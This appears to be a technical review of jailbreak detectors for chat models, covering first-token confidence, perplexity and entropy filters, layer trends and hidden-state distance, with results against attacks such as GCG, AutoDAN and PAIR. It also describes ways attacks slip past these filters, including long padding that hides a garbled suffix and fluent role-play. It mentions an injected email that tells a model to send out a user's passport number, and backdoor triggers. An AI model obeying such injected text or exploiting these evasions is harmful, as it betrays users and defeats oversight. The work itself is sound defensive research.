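The main tests used two sizes each of Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, all open chat models from 2023. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, which contains 520 of them. The benign prompts came from conversations between people and GPT-4, a set of reasoning problems and a language-understanding benchmark. The researchers used training data to choose each temperature, so the method needs some examples of attacks.

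They also tested each component separately. In the table, the number before the slash is the AUROC against AutoDAN, and the number after it is the AUROC against Cipher, an attack that uses coded messages.

| Version | Llama2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence alone | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.16 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.48 |
| With temperature only | 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.17 / 0.80 | 0.71 / 0.49 |
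| With instruction only | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.84 / 0.82 |
| With both | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.83 |

Most of the improvement comes from the instruction, which also corrects the reversed signal for AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B. In the paper's main results, the "First Token" baseline has the same figures as the temperature-only version, so it already includes one of the method's two components.

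The main results cover more attacks and are written as two AUROCs separated by a slash, the first for first-token confidence with temperature scaling and the second for the full method. AdvPrompter uses a language model to write readable jailbreaks, but too few of them worked on Llama 2 to give a reliable result.

| Attack | Llama2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
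| AutoDAN | 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.17 / 0.80 | 0.05 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 0.89 |
| AdvPrompter | – | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.72 | 0.33 / 0.73 |
| Cipher | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.30 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.83 |

GCG's garbled suffixes are the strangest text in these tests, yet Vicuna-7B was almost always more confident in its first token after a GCG prompt than after a benign one. Unfamiliar input alone is therefore not enough to lower that confidence. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure", and a very successful search would better explain the high confidence, although nobody has tested this directly.

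On Vicuna-7B, flagging high confidence instead of low would detect GCG and AutoDAN better than the full method does, but the AUROC would be only 0.15 against AdvPrompter and 0.20 against Cipher. Whether high or low confidence indicates an attack depends on the type of attack as well as the model, and an operator doesn't know in advance which type to expect. The added instruction is useful mainly because it lets one rule work for all four attacks, even though it considerably worsens detection of AdvPrompter on Vicuna-13B.

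Chen and colleagues suggest that the instruction raises confidence on benign prompts and has less effect on jailbreaks because the model attends to it less there. The instruction affirms the model's abilities, but this doesn't seem to matter much. On Llama2-7B, "Let's think step by step" gave an AUROC of 0.96 against AutoDAN, matching the best of the other instructions compared. Against Cipher, three of the four instructions did slightly worse than no instruction.

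At the thresholds the paper reports for AutoDAN, the full method flagged 93% of jailbreaks and 13% of benign prompts on Llama2-7B, and 68% and 23% on Vicuna-7B. The results for attacks developed on other models were better than those for Vicuna-7B, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on Llama 3 8B and 0.94 to 0.96 on ChatGPT-3.5.

The researchers also replaced the written instruction with a learned one, a set of vectors that need not correspond to any words. Training pushed the first-token distribution toward certainty for benign prompts and toward uniformity for jailbreaks, using KL divergence to measure the remaining gap. On Vicuna-7B, this raised the AUROC against AutoDAN from 0.80 to 0.997. It also raised the AUROC against Cipher, which wasn't in the training data, but only from 0.86 to 0.93. An attacker who knows the detector can still evade the version that uses a written instruction.

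Averaging confidence over more of the reply improved detection for some combinations of model and attack but made detection of AutoDAN much worse. One possible reason is that the next few words are almost certain once a model has begun a dictated phrase such as "Sure, here is how to".

### Single Pass Detection

Candogan and colleagues train a classifier on examples instead of deciding in advance whether high or low confidence indicates an attack. They had noticed that a model usually has only one or two likely first tokens after a benign prompt but more after an attack, which raises the entropy. Their method, Single Pass Detection, records the negative log-probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions in the reply. It passes these 250 numbers to a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between benign prompts and attacks.

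The table shows the share of prompts it flagged. All the attacks in the test had succeeded. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a request until the target complies, and PAP uses persuasion techniques.

| Prompts | Llama2-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99.8% | 99% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 96% |
| PAIR | – | 79% |
| PAP | – | 84% |
| Benign instructions (AlpacaEval) | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| Benign factual questions (QNLI) | 0% | 11.7% |

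Overall, the method detected 99.8% of the attacks on Llama2-7B with a false positive rate below 1%. It again did worse on Vicuna-13B, detecting 93.7% of the attacks with a false positive rate of about 12%. With one training example of each attack, the detection rate was still 97% on Llama2-7B, but it fell to 76% on Vicuna-13B, where the false positive rate rose to 23%.

The method transfers poorly between kinds of attack. These are the detection rates on Vicuna-13B when the classifier had seen only one attack in training:

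| Tested on | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 13% |
| PAIR | 5% | 0% | 83% |
| PAP | 36% | 3% | 84% |

A classifier trained on GCG prompts caught none of AutoDAN's, though it should have caught at least some if every jailbreak flattened the model's probabilities in the same way. This is evidence against a single signature that all jailbreaks leave in the first few tokens of the reply. It doesn't prove that the two attacks have opposite effects, because this kind of classifier can fit its training examples very closely. PAIR and PAP, which both produce fluent requests written by a language model, seem to have more in common with each other.

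The classifier can also mistake unfamiliar benign prompts for jailbreaks. On Vicuna-13B, it flagged 68% of harmless programming prompts when its training data contained none. Adding 200 of them reduced this to 9%. On Llama2-7B, the rate was 0.2% even without them.

The full method needs more probabilities than some commercial services provide. For OpenAI's models, Candogan and colleagues could get only the five largest at each position, so they used 25 positions instead of five. This version detected 87% of attacks on GPT-3.5, 85% on GPT-4 and 91% on GPT-4o-mini, with false positive rates of 10%, 9.5% and 13%. The GPT-4 test included only 40 attacks, and the detector caught all 25 from AutoDAN but only 9 of the 15 from GCG. Under the same restriction, detection stayed at 100% on Llama2-7B but dropped to 79% on Vicuna-13B. The operator also can't decide whether to block a reply until the model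 has generated 25 tokens of it.

### Divergence from ordinary replies

A detector could also compare the whole first-token distribution for a prompt with the average distribution for benign prompts. Suppose that the model in the example about the novel gives benign prompts an average probability of 0.90 for "Sure", 0.02 for "Sorry" and 0.08 for everything else. If everything else counts as a single outcome, the KL divergence from this average is 3.56 for the plain request, 0.98 for the jailbreak that barely works and 0.03 for the one that works easily. The divergence is largest for the request that the model refuses and smallest for the most successful attack, so it can track refusal instead of attack.

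Candogan and colleagues measured a divergence of this kind on Llama2-7B. For individual benign prompts, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.62, with a mean of 0.21. During GCG attacks it was between 0.2 and 0.5, entirely within the benign range. A threshold on the divergence alone would therefore work poorly, so their classifier must rely on finer details of the probabilities. When the researchers made GCG imitate benign output by minimizing the divergence as well as its usual loss, it never succeeded within 500 steps, although ordinary GCG usually needed 20 to 300.

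BEAT, a detector for backdoors, has also confused attacks with the absence of refusal. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that makes a model comply with harmful requests. BEAT relies on the fact that appending text with the trigger to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested BEAT on five models with backdoors, using a varied collection of conversations to measure false alarms. At a false positive rate of 2%, BEAT detected between 0.3% and 32% of the prompts with triggers.

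Zhong and Raghunathan noticed that harmless instructions can keep a model from refusing, just as a backdoor trigger can. If the text appended to a harmful request asks for a summary of the passage above, the model summarizes the request harmlessly instead of refusing, even though the appended text contains no trigger.

### SENTRY and plain harmful requests

The tests of Free Jailbreak Detection and Single Pass Detection lack a comparison group of plain harmful requests. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, include such requests. Their detector, SENTRY, has the model write ten tokens, choosing the likeliest one each time, and computes

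score = Σ rᵢ(−ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the *i*th token and rᵢ is its relevance. A token is relevant if deleting it changes the meaning of its sentence, and the relevances sum to 1. Because the model always chooses the likeliest token, pᵢ is the MSP at that position. The score is therefore a weighted average of the negative logarithm of the MSP. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 and relevances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.48. With equal weights it would be 0.34.

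SENTRY stands for "semantic entropy-based attack recognition system", but it doesn't compute semantic entropy in the usual sense. Doing so would require sampling several replies to each prompt, grouping them by meaning, and calculating the entropy over the groups.

The jailbreaks combine harmful requests with techniques such as role-play, randomly inserted color words and an instruction to answer in code. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores for 50 prompts in each group.

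| Model | Benign | Plain harmful | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

Llama 2 was far more certain when refusing a plain harmful request than when answering a harmless one. So on most of these models, the harmful topic can't explain the jailbreaks' high scores. On Falcon3, every jailbreak failed and the scores stayed low, as expected from confident refusals.

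The strange format could still account for the high scores. Rubenbauer and colleagues didn't test harmless requests in the same wrapping, and a gardening question full of color words and instructions to reply in code might make a model just as uncertain. The 50 jailbreaks for each model differed only in the request inside the wrapping, so they amount to repeated trials of one attack.

Comparing the models gives some support to the idea that a tendency to refuse survives the jailbreak. Vicuna complied with 86% of the plain harmful requests, according to a keyword search for refusals, so it had little tendency to refuse in the first place, and its score didn't rise for jailbreaks. Rubenbauer and colleagues likewise conclude that their method depends on prior safety training. But Mistral complied with 62% of the plain requests, and its score still rose clearly. This is evidence against the idea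 unless the keyword search, which is poorly suited to both models, missed many of Mistral's refusals.

SENTRY sets its threshold at the value that a quarter of the benign prompts exceed. This requires no examples of attacks, but it results in a false positive rate of about 25%. The detection rate was 94% to 100% on four Llama models, 77% on Mistral and 33% on Vicuna. Weighting by relevance improved the balance of detection and false alarms on five of the seven models for which the paper reports a comparison, but it made no difference on Llama 2 and worsened the balance on Vicuna.

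False alarms could be more common in practice. The threshold for Llama 3 8B was 0.21, based on 50 benign prompts that another language model had written. On a larger collection of prompts that Llama 3 didn't refuse, the middle half of the values averaged 0.24, so the same threshold would probably flag around half of those prompts. Some of them may have been harmful, since the researchers counted a prompt as benign if the reply contained no refusal keywords.

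### Models that reason before answering

None of the models in these tests dates from 2026, and only one, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B, is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its results are hard to interpret. Both quartiles of its jailbreak scores were 0.81, which suggests that it began most of the 50 replies with the same ten tokens. The keyword search counted 94% of the plain harmful requests as successes, but it examined only the first ten tokens of each reply, and a reasoning model may not have reached its answer or any refusal by then.

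If a model opens every output with a fixed marker to show that its reasoning has begun, the MSP at the first token carries almost no information, because the marker's probability is close to 1 for every prompt.

*The First Token Knows* (2026), a paper on detecting false answers, measures confidence at the first token with real content, skipping punctuation and fixed prefixes such as "Answer:". It rescales the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens to sum to 1, calculates their entropy H and uses 1 − H/log 100 as the confidence. A model split evenly between "Sure" and "Sorry" would still get 0.85, because log 2 is small compared with log 100, so a jailbreak detector that used this measure would need a threshold close to 1.

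For a reasoning model, it isn't obvious which token to use. The first word of the reasoning may be a filler such as "Okay", whatever the request. The first word of the final answer contains more information about whether the model will comply, but it may come thousands of tokens later, after most of the computation that early detection is meant to save. By then the reasoning may also have determined whether the model will comply, so its confidence would be high in either case.

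*SelfGrader* (2026) detects jailbreaks from the logits of number tokens, so its signal doesn't depend on whether the reply opens with "Sure", "Certainly" or a fixed marker.

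## Perplexity and entropy within the prompt

A perplexity filter examines only the prompt and flags it if a language model assigns its text too low a probability. This is the most direct test of the premise that attacks differ greatly from normal text. Researchers first tried such filters on jailbreaks in 2023, mainly against GCG, whose garbled suffixes fit this premise well.

### The filters of 2023

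Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts and 175,000 benign ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000. All scored above 200 except some that still had the row of exclamation marks the GCG search starts from.

Most benign prompts in correct English had much lower perplexity than the attacks, but some benign prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases that contained foreign words, formulas, code, misspellings or odd symbols. To reduce false alarms, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length. Length helps because a GCG prompt has a complete request and a long suffix, while many of the benign prompts with huge perplexities were very short. In the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 suffix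 attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter on five open chat models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, so all of those requests passed. At most 1% of GCG prompts passed, but the filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, from 3% with Falcon to 11% with Vicuna. AdvBench requests are plain English sentences, so a threshold based on them is too strict for the wider range of text people type. Jain and colleagues concluded that such a filter shouldn't reject prompts by itself, though it could send them on for other checks.

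### Long prompts and short suffixes

Because perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a prompt, ordinary text can hide a garbled suffix. The logarithm of the whole prompt's perplexity is the average of the logarithms for its parts, weighted by their lengths. Suppose that a suffix of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 100,000 and the text before it has a perplexity of 20:

| Tokens before the suffix | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
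|---|---|
| 15 | 2,600 |
| 180 | 47 |
| 980 | 24 |

A threshold of 1,000 catches the first prompt easily. The third prompt's perplexity is only slightly higher than it would be without the suffix, so no usable threshold would catch it. An attacker could get this result by pasting a long article before the request.

A windowed filter avoids the problem by dividing the prompt into short chunks and flagging the prompt if any chunk has a high perplexity. With chunks of 10 tokens, a 20-token suffix fills at least one chunk, so the maximum chunk perplexity is 100,000 in all three prompts. A five-token suffix fills at most half a chunk, which lowers the maximum to about 1,400, or less if the suffix straddles two chunks.

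The drawback is that one strange chunk is enough to flag a prompt, and a long benign prompt has many chunks. If each chunk independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a benign prompt with 100 chunks would have about a 10% chance of a false alarm. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter caught all the GCG prompts, but it also flagged 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and 16% with Guanaco.

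*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) labels individual tokens instead of fixed chunks. The method assumes that adversarial prompts contain very improbable tokens and that these tokens form unbroken runs. It models normal tokens with GPT-2's predictions and adversarial tokens as random draws in which every printable token is equally likely. It then looks for the labeling with the lowest total penalty. Each token adds −log p, where p is its probability under the model for its label, and each switch between "normal" and "adversarial" adds 20. With the default settings, each adversarial label also subtracts 1.

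If there are 50,000 printable tokens, the penalty for labeling a token adversarial is (log 50,000) − 1, or 9.8. The penalty for labeling the suffix tokens in the table normal averages 11.5 each. Labeling all 20 adversarial therefore reduces the token penalties by about 34, more than the 20 added by one switch. For a single rare word with a penalty of 15 within a normal sentence, the reduction would be only 5, and isolating the word would take two switches, which add 40. The method therefore correctly labels the word normal.

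Hu and colleagues report perfect detection on 107 GCG prompts, even with the smallest version of GPT-2, which runs on a CPU. The method also located the suffix quite accurately. However, their benign class consisted of plain natural-language requests from the same source as the attacks. The test therefore shows that the method can distinguish a request with a garbled suffix from one without, but not how often it would flag a recipe in Turkish or a page of error messages.

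### Fluent attacks and strange but innocent text

All these filters rely on attacks being improbable text, which fluent jailbreaks are not. Those in *WildTeaming at Scale*, for example, have an average perplexity of about 9. Dividing such a prompt into chunks doesn't help, because no part of it is garbled. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent attacks, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds.

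The same weakness appears in attacks hidden in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email that tells the model to send the user's passport number to a stranger. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that attacks written by three automatic methods still succeeded 65%, 98% and nearly 100% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with a perplexity filter, although none of the methods had been adapted to evade the filter.

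Harmless text can also have high perplexity. According to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" a perplexity of 1,045. The extra letter pushes the sentence over the threshold of about 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas when they used perplexity alone.

Prompts in other languages cause a similar problem because perplexity depends on the scoring model's training data. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, notes that GPT-2 was trained mostly on English and that its probabilities for other languages are weaker and less stable. A high score for a Finnish prompt may therefore show only that GPT-2 was trained on little Finnish. A scoring model trained on more languages should produce fewer of these false alarms, but code, formulas and typing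 errors would still cause them.

### Entropy as a running sum

A detector can also track entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token at each position in the prompt. Entropy depends only on the model's prediction, while perplexity also depends on which token actually appears. After "Once upon a", a model is almost certain that the next word is "time", so the entropy is low. If the next word is "bicycle" instead, the perplexity rises sharply, but the entropy at that position is still low.

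Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) argue in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* that even fluent suffixes tend to raise the entropy. Their intuition is that an attacker searching for a suffix that is both readable and effective needs plausible words to choose from at each step, and high entropy means that many words are plausible.

Their detector first measures what is normal for a given deployment. It computes the entropy at each token of the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator puts before every conversation. It takes the median of these values as the baseline and measures their spread by the median distance from it, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting either number. Each entropy H in the user's message then becomes

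Z = (H − baseline) / spread.

The detector adds these values up with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which engineers have long used to notice when a process has shifted. After each token, the running sum is

W = max(0, previous W + Z − k),

where k is a constant that makes the detector less sensitive, set to 0 in the main tests. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Suppose that the baseline is 2.0, the spread is 0.5 and the threshold is 5:

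| Token | Entropy | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

The high entropy at token 1 has no lasting effect, because the next token resets the sum to zero. From token 4 on, the entropy is mostly above the baseline, so the sum grows, apart from a dip at token 7, and triggers the alarm at token 8. The last reset was at token 3, so the detector estimates that the suffix began at token 4.

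The actual threshold on Llama 2 7B was much higher, about 43.9 in the plots by Alshaalan and Rodrigues. A suffix that raises the entropy by an average of one unit of spread would need about 44 tokens to trigger an alarm, and a 20-token suffix would have to raise it by an average of 2.2 units. In their tests, W rose abruptly after a GCG suffix began and more gradually after a fluent one.

Long prompts can also cause false alarms. With k at 0, nothing pulls the sum down on average, so it can drift upward by chance. If the Z values in a benign prompt were independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the highest value of W over 1,000 tokens would average about 40, which is close to the threshold. Real entropies aren't independent, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that operators should test the detector on long documents before relying on it.

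### The six-model test

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attacks, each made up of a harmful request and a suffix. The suffixes came from GCG, AdvPrompter, BEAST and two methods called AutoDAN. BEAST searches for several candidate continuations in parallel. One AutoDAN method writes a readable suffix from left to right, and the other, AutoDAN-HGA, works like the AutoDAN in the tests of first-token confidence.

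For comparison, they took 1,012 benign prompts from a multilingual set of questions and a large set of instructions, chosen so that their perplexity distribution matched that of the three attacks designed to be fluent. The table shows the AUROCs, with the chunk size of the windowed filter chosen separately for each model.

| Model | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Best windowed perplexity | Running sum of entropy |
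|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The gap on Llama 2 7B, 0.88 against 0.46, is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare in ordinary use. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose benign prompts with the same perplexities as the fluent attacks, so, as they note, perplexity was bound to score close to 0.5. The windowed filter is a better comparison, and the running sum clearly beats it on three models. On the other three, the difference is small or the filter does better.

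The running sum also matters more than the choice of entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced each token's entropy with −log p for the token that actually appeared, the quantity that perplexity averages, the AUROC on Llama 2 7B rose from 0.88 to 0.92. The order of the tokens therefore contains information that is lost in the average. Suppose the values of −log p are 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1 in one prompt and 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 in another. Both average 3, so the prompts have the same perplexity. With a baseline of 3 and a spread of 1, the running sum never exceeds 2 in the first prompt but reaches 6 in the second. An adversarial suffix at the end of a normal request produces the second pattern.

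On Llama 2 7B, every alarm the detector raised on an attack came inside the suffix, while windowed filters often flagged a chunk that began before it. But about 20% of the prompts the detector flagged were benign. Together with its F1 score of 0.82, this implies that it detected about 84% of attacks with a false positive rate of about 22%. That rate is high, although the benign prompts were unusually difficult.

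The running sum's advantage over windowed perplexity disappears on new types of attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one type of attack, then tested the detector on that type. Averaged over all five types, F1 was 0.47 for the running sum and 0.48 for the best windowed filter. The comparison slightly favors the windowed filter, because it used whichever chunk size did best in each test. A more sensitive version of the running sum, with k at −0.5, scored 0.51.

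These F1 scores are low partly because each test had far fewer attacks than benign prompts. A detector with the error rates above would have an F1 score of about 0.57 on 200 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts, even if it handled the new attacks just as well. The AUROCs, which don't depend on the ratio of attacks to benign prompts, remained close to 0.9 for both methods in the more sensitive setting. The methods' ranking of prompts therefore seems to generalize to new attacks better than the F1 scores suggest, but there is little sign that entropy generalizes better than perplexity.

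The method also assumes that an attack is a normal request followed by a suffix. A jailbreak written as a role-play from the start may have no point where the entropy shifts, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues didn't test any such prompts.

### How the benign prompts affect the result

The same filter can look excellent or useless depending on which benign prompts researchers compare the attacks with. The token-level method of Hu and colleagues had a perfect score when the benign prompts were plain English requests, but perplexity did no better than guessing when the benign prompts were matched to the fluent attacks.

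In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept the same 724 attacks and changed only the benign prompts. They first used benign prompts with perplexities matching those of the fluent attacks, then prompts with about twice those perplexities, and then three times.

| Benign perplexity relative to fluent attacks | AUROC, windowed perplexity | AUROC, running sum of entropy |
|---|---|---|
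| Equal | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Double | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Triple | 0.67 | 0.90 |

In the last case, the windowed filter's best threshold by F1 flagged 99% of the benign prompts. The running sum's AUROC rose even though the attacks were the same, so the increase doesn't mean it had become better at detecting them.

Choosing benign prompts for their high perplexity selects the ones a perplexity filter is most likely to flag by mistake, which puts it at a disadvantage against detectors that make different mistakes. A few rare names, for instance, can raise a prompt's perplexity while barely affecting the entropy elsewhere. Such prompts make a useful stress test because real users write them, but the test can't show which detector would raise fewer false alarms in a deployment where most prompts are plain English.

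For the test with varying perplexities, Alshaalan and Rodrigues excluded Swahili and Finnish from this difficult benign set because the models split text in these languages into tokens in extreme ways. Speakers of these languages may be among the users such a detector would flag most often.

### Entropy trends across layers

The entropies discussed so far come from the model's final output. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for a signal at earlier layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to a hidden state from the middle of the network, skipping the layers in between. This gives a rough version of what the model would predict if it stopped there. Computing the entropy of that prediction at every token gives a series of values for each layer.

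Nikolenko and colleagues compared the average of each series with measures of its trend. One is Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs in which entropy rises from the earlier token to the later one, minus the share in which it falls. For entropies of 5, 4, 4.5 and 2, one pair rises and five fall, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. Another measure, which they call monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction was downward on Llama and Qwen and upward on Gemma. In the example, two of the three steps go down, so the monotonicity is 0.67 on Llama.

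They tested these measures on three sets of harmful prompts and two sets of benign ones. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six harmful-benign pairs, at a layer about 69% of the way through each network and at the last layer.

| Measure and layer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy, middle | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Average entropy, last | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
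| Monotonicity, middle | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Monotonicity, last | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Kendall's τ, middle | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's τ, last | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

At the middle layer, monotonicity is clearly more informative than the average on all three models. Both trend measures weaken at the last layer, only slightly on Qwen but nearly to chance on Gemma. The abstract's claim that averages carry little signal is too broad. On Llama and Qwen, the average entropy at the last layer separates the two groups almost as well as the best trend measure, and measuring it doesn't require access to the middle layers.

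Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the benign prompts with the benign part of JailbreakBench, whose requests resemble harmful ones in subject and wording, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste." On Llama, the average AUROC for monotonicity fell from 0.941 to 0.348. The harmful prompts, model and layer stayed the same, so the new benign prompts caused the drop. The AUROC fell to 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma.

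They attribute the fall to overlap between the two groups, but overlap alone could only lower the AUROC to 0.5. A value of 0.348 means that the benign prompts usually showed the "harmful" trend more strongly than the harmful ones did, so something other than harm must be producing it. Llama's signal was almost completely reversed against StrongREJECT, one of the three harmful sets, with an AUROC of 0.09.

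The trend probably isn't detecting the presence of an attack either. Nikolenko and colleagues call the prompts in the harmful sets, AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, jailbreak prompts, but most are plain harmful requests with no suffix, role-play or other attempt to get around a refusal. The high AUROCs therefore show that the trend can separate these requests from everyday ones, and the difference could lie in their subject or phrasing. The versions of Llama and Gemma tested hadn't been through chat training, so a conflict with learned refusals can't explain the results on those two models.

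Length is another possible cause. A model's uncertainty usually falls over the first few tokens of a text, as context accumulates. This initial fall makes up most of the series in a ten-word request but hardly affects the trend in a prompt of several paragraphs. Short requests would then look "harmful" on Llama and Qwen regardless of their content, although the upward trend on Gemma would need a different explanation. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with length, topic and perplexity to future work.

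## Distance in the model's hidden states

Entropy reduces a model's prediction to one number. The hidden state behind that prediction has thousands of coordinates, and a prompt may look unusual there even if its perplexity, its entropy and the first word of the reply all look normal. To measure the Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a prompt to a chat model, an operator can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a token position.
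2. Run a reference set of benign prompts through the model and record the hidden state at that layer and position for each one.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of these vectors.
4. Record the hidden state of each new prompt in the same way and compute its distance from the mean.
5. Flag the prompt if the distance exceeds a threshold, such as the value that 5% of benign prompts exceed.

Most detectors use the hidden state of the prompt's last token. In a chat model, a token's hidden state can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. The main alternative is to average the hidden states of all tokens. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compared the two in a nearest-neighbor detector. The last token worked better in three of four settings, and averaging produced false positive rates above 80% on text.

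### Estimating the covariance

A reference set with slightly more prompts than coordinates is enough to compute MD, but it gives a poor estimate of the covariance. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution with d coordinates and the reference set has n prompts, the reference prompts' own squared MDs average d(n − 1)/n. For new benign prompts from the same distribution, the average is

d(n² − 1) / [n(n − d − 2)].

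| Coordinates | Reference prompts | Average squared MD, reference prompts | Average squared MD, new benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 4,095 | 22,705 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 4,096 | 4,271 |
| 64 | 100 | 63 | 188 |
| 15 | 100 | 15 | 18 |

With 5,000 reference prompts and 4,096 coordinates, new benign prompts have more than five times the squared distance of the reference prompts, so a threshold based on the reference prompts would flag nearly all new benign prompts. The gap arises because the reference prompts happen to vary very little in some directions, and MD divides a new prompt's normal squared deviation by that small variance. An operator should therefore set the threshold using benign prompts that were not used in the fit.

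One remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the reference set varies most. But an attack may differ from benign prompts mainly in a direction that PCA discards.

Another option is shrinkage, which blends the covariance matrix with a simpler one or adds a constant to the variance in every direction. If the estimated variance in one direction is 0.000001, a deviation of 0.01 adds 100 to the squared distance. Adding 0.01 to the variance reduces this contribution to about 0.01, but hardly changes the contribution from a direction with a variance of 4. The Ledoit-Wolf method calculates the amount of shrinkage from the data.

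A detector can also use a few features chosen for the task instead of the hidden state, or compare the prompt with its nearest neighbors, which requires no covariance matrix.

### Distance from safe and unsafe prompts

AdaptiveGuard measures distance in the hidden states of its guard model, not those of the chat model. Yang and colleagues built the guard from GPT-2 with a toll road company's virtual assistant in mind. The guard averages its second-to-last layer's hidden states over the prompt. It flags the prompt as out-of-distribution (OOD) if this average is farther than a set threshold from both the mean for safe prompts and the mean for unsafe prompts.

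The test included 1,050 jailbreaks made with ten methods, among them role-play, ciphers and translation into Zulu. The ordinary prompts were 314 safe requests and 640 plainly unsafe ones. AdaptiveGuard detected 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 3.5%, although the researchers had set a threshold that only 1% of the training prompts exceeded. MD also balanced detection and false alarms better than the energy score did.

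Prompt length might explain the result, but the harmful topic can't, because most of the ordinary prompts were plain harmful requests. The reference prompts all had fewer than 100 characters, to match what the company's customers usually type, whereas role-play jailbreaks can run to hundreds of words. Yang and colleagues report no separate false positive rate for long harmless prompts. The guard had also trained on 17,176 jailbreaks and learned to give jailbreaks a different energy from ordinary prompts, so its hidden states may already have separated the two well.

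After flagging a prompt, AdaptiveGuard updates the guard by training a small set of added weights. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance on other prompts made with the same attack. After updating on all ten attacks in sequence, it classified every held-out jailbreak as unsafe. But these updates used only true jailbreaks. In deployment, some flagged prompts would be benign, and training on them could make the guard block more prompts like them.

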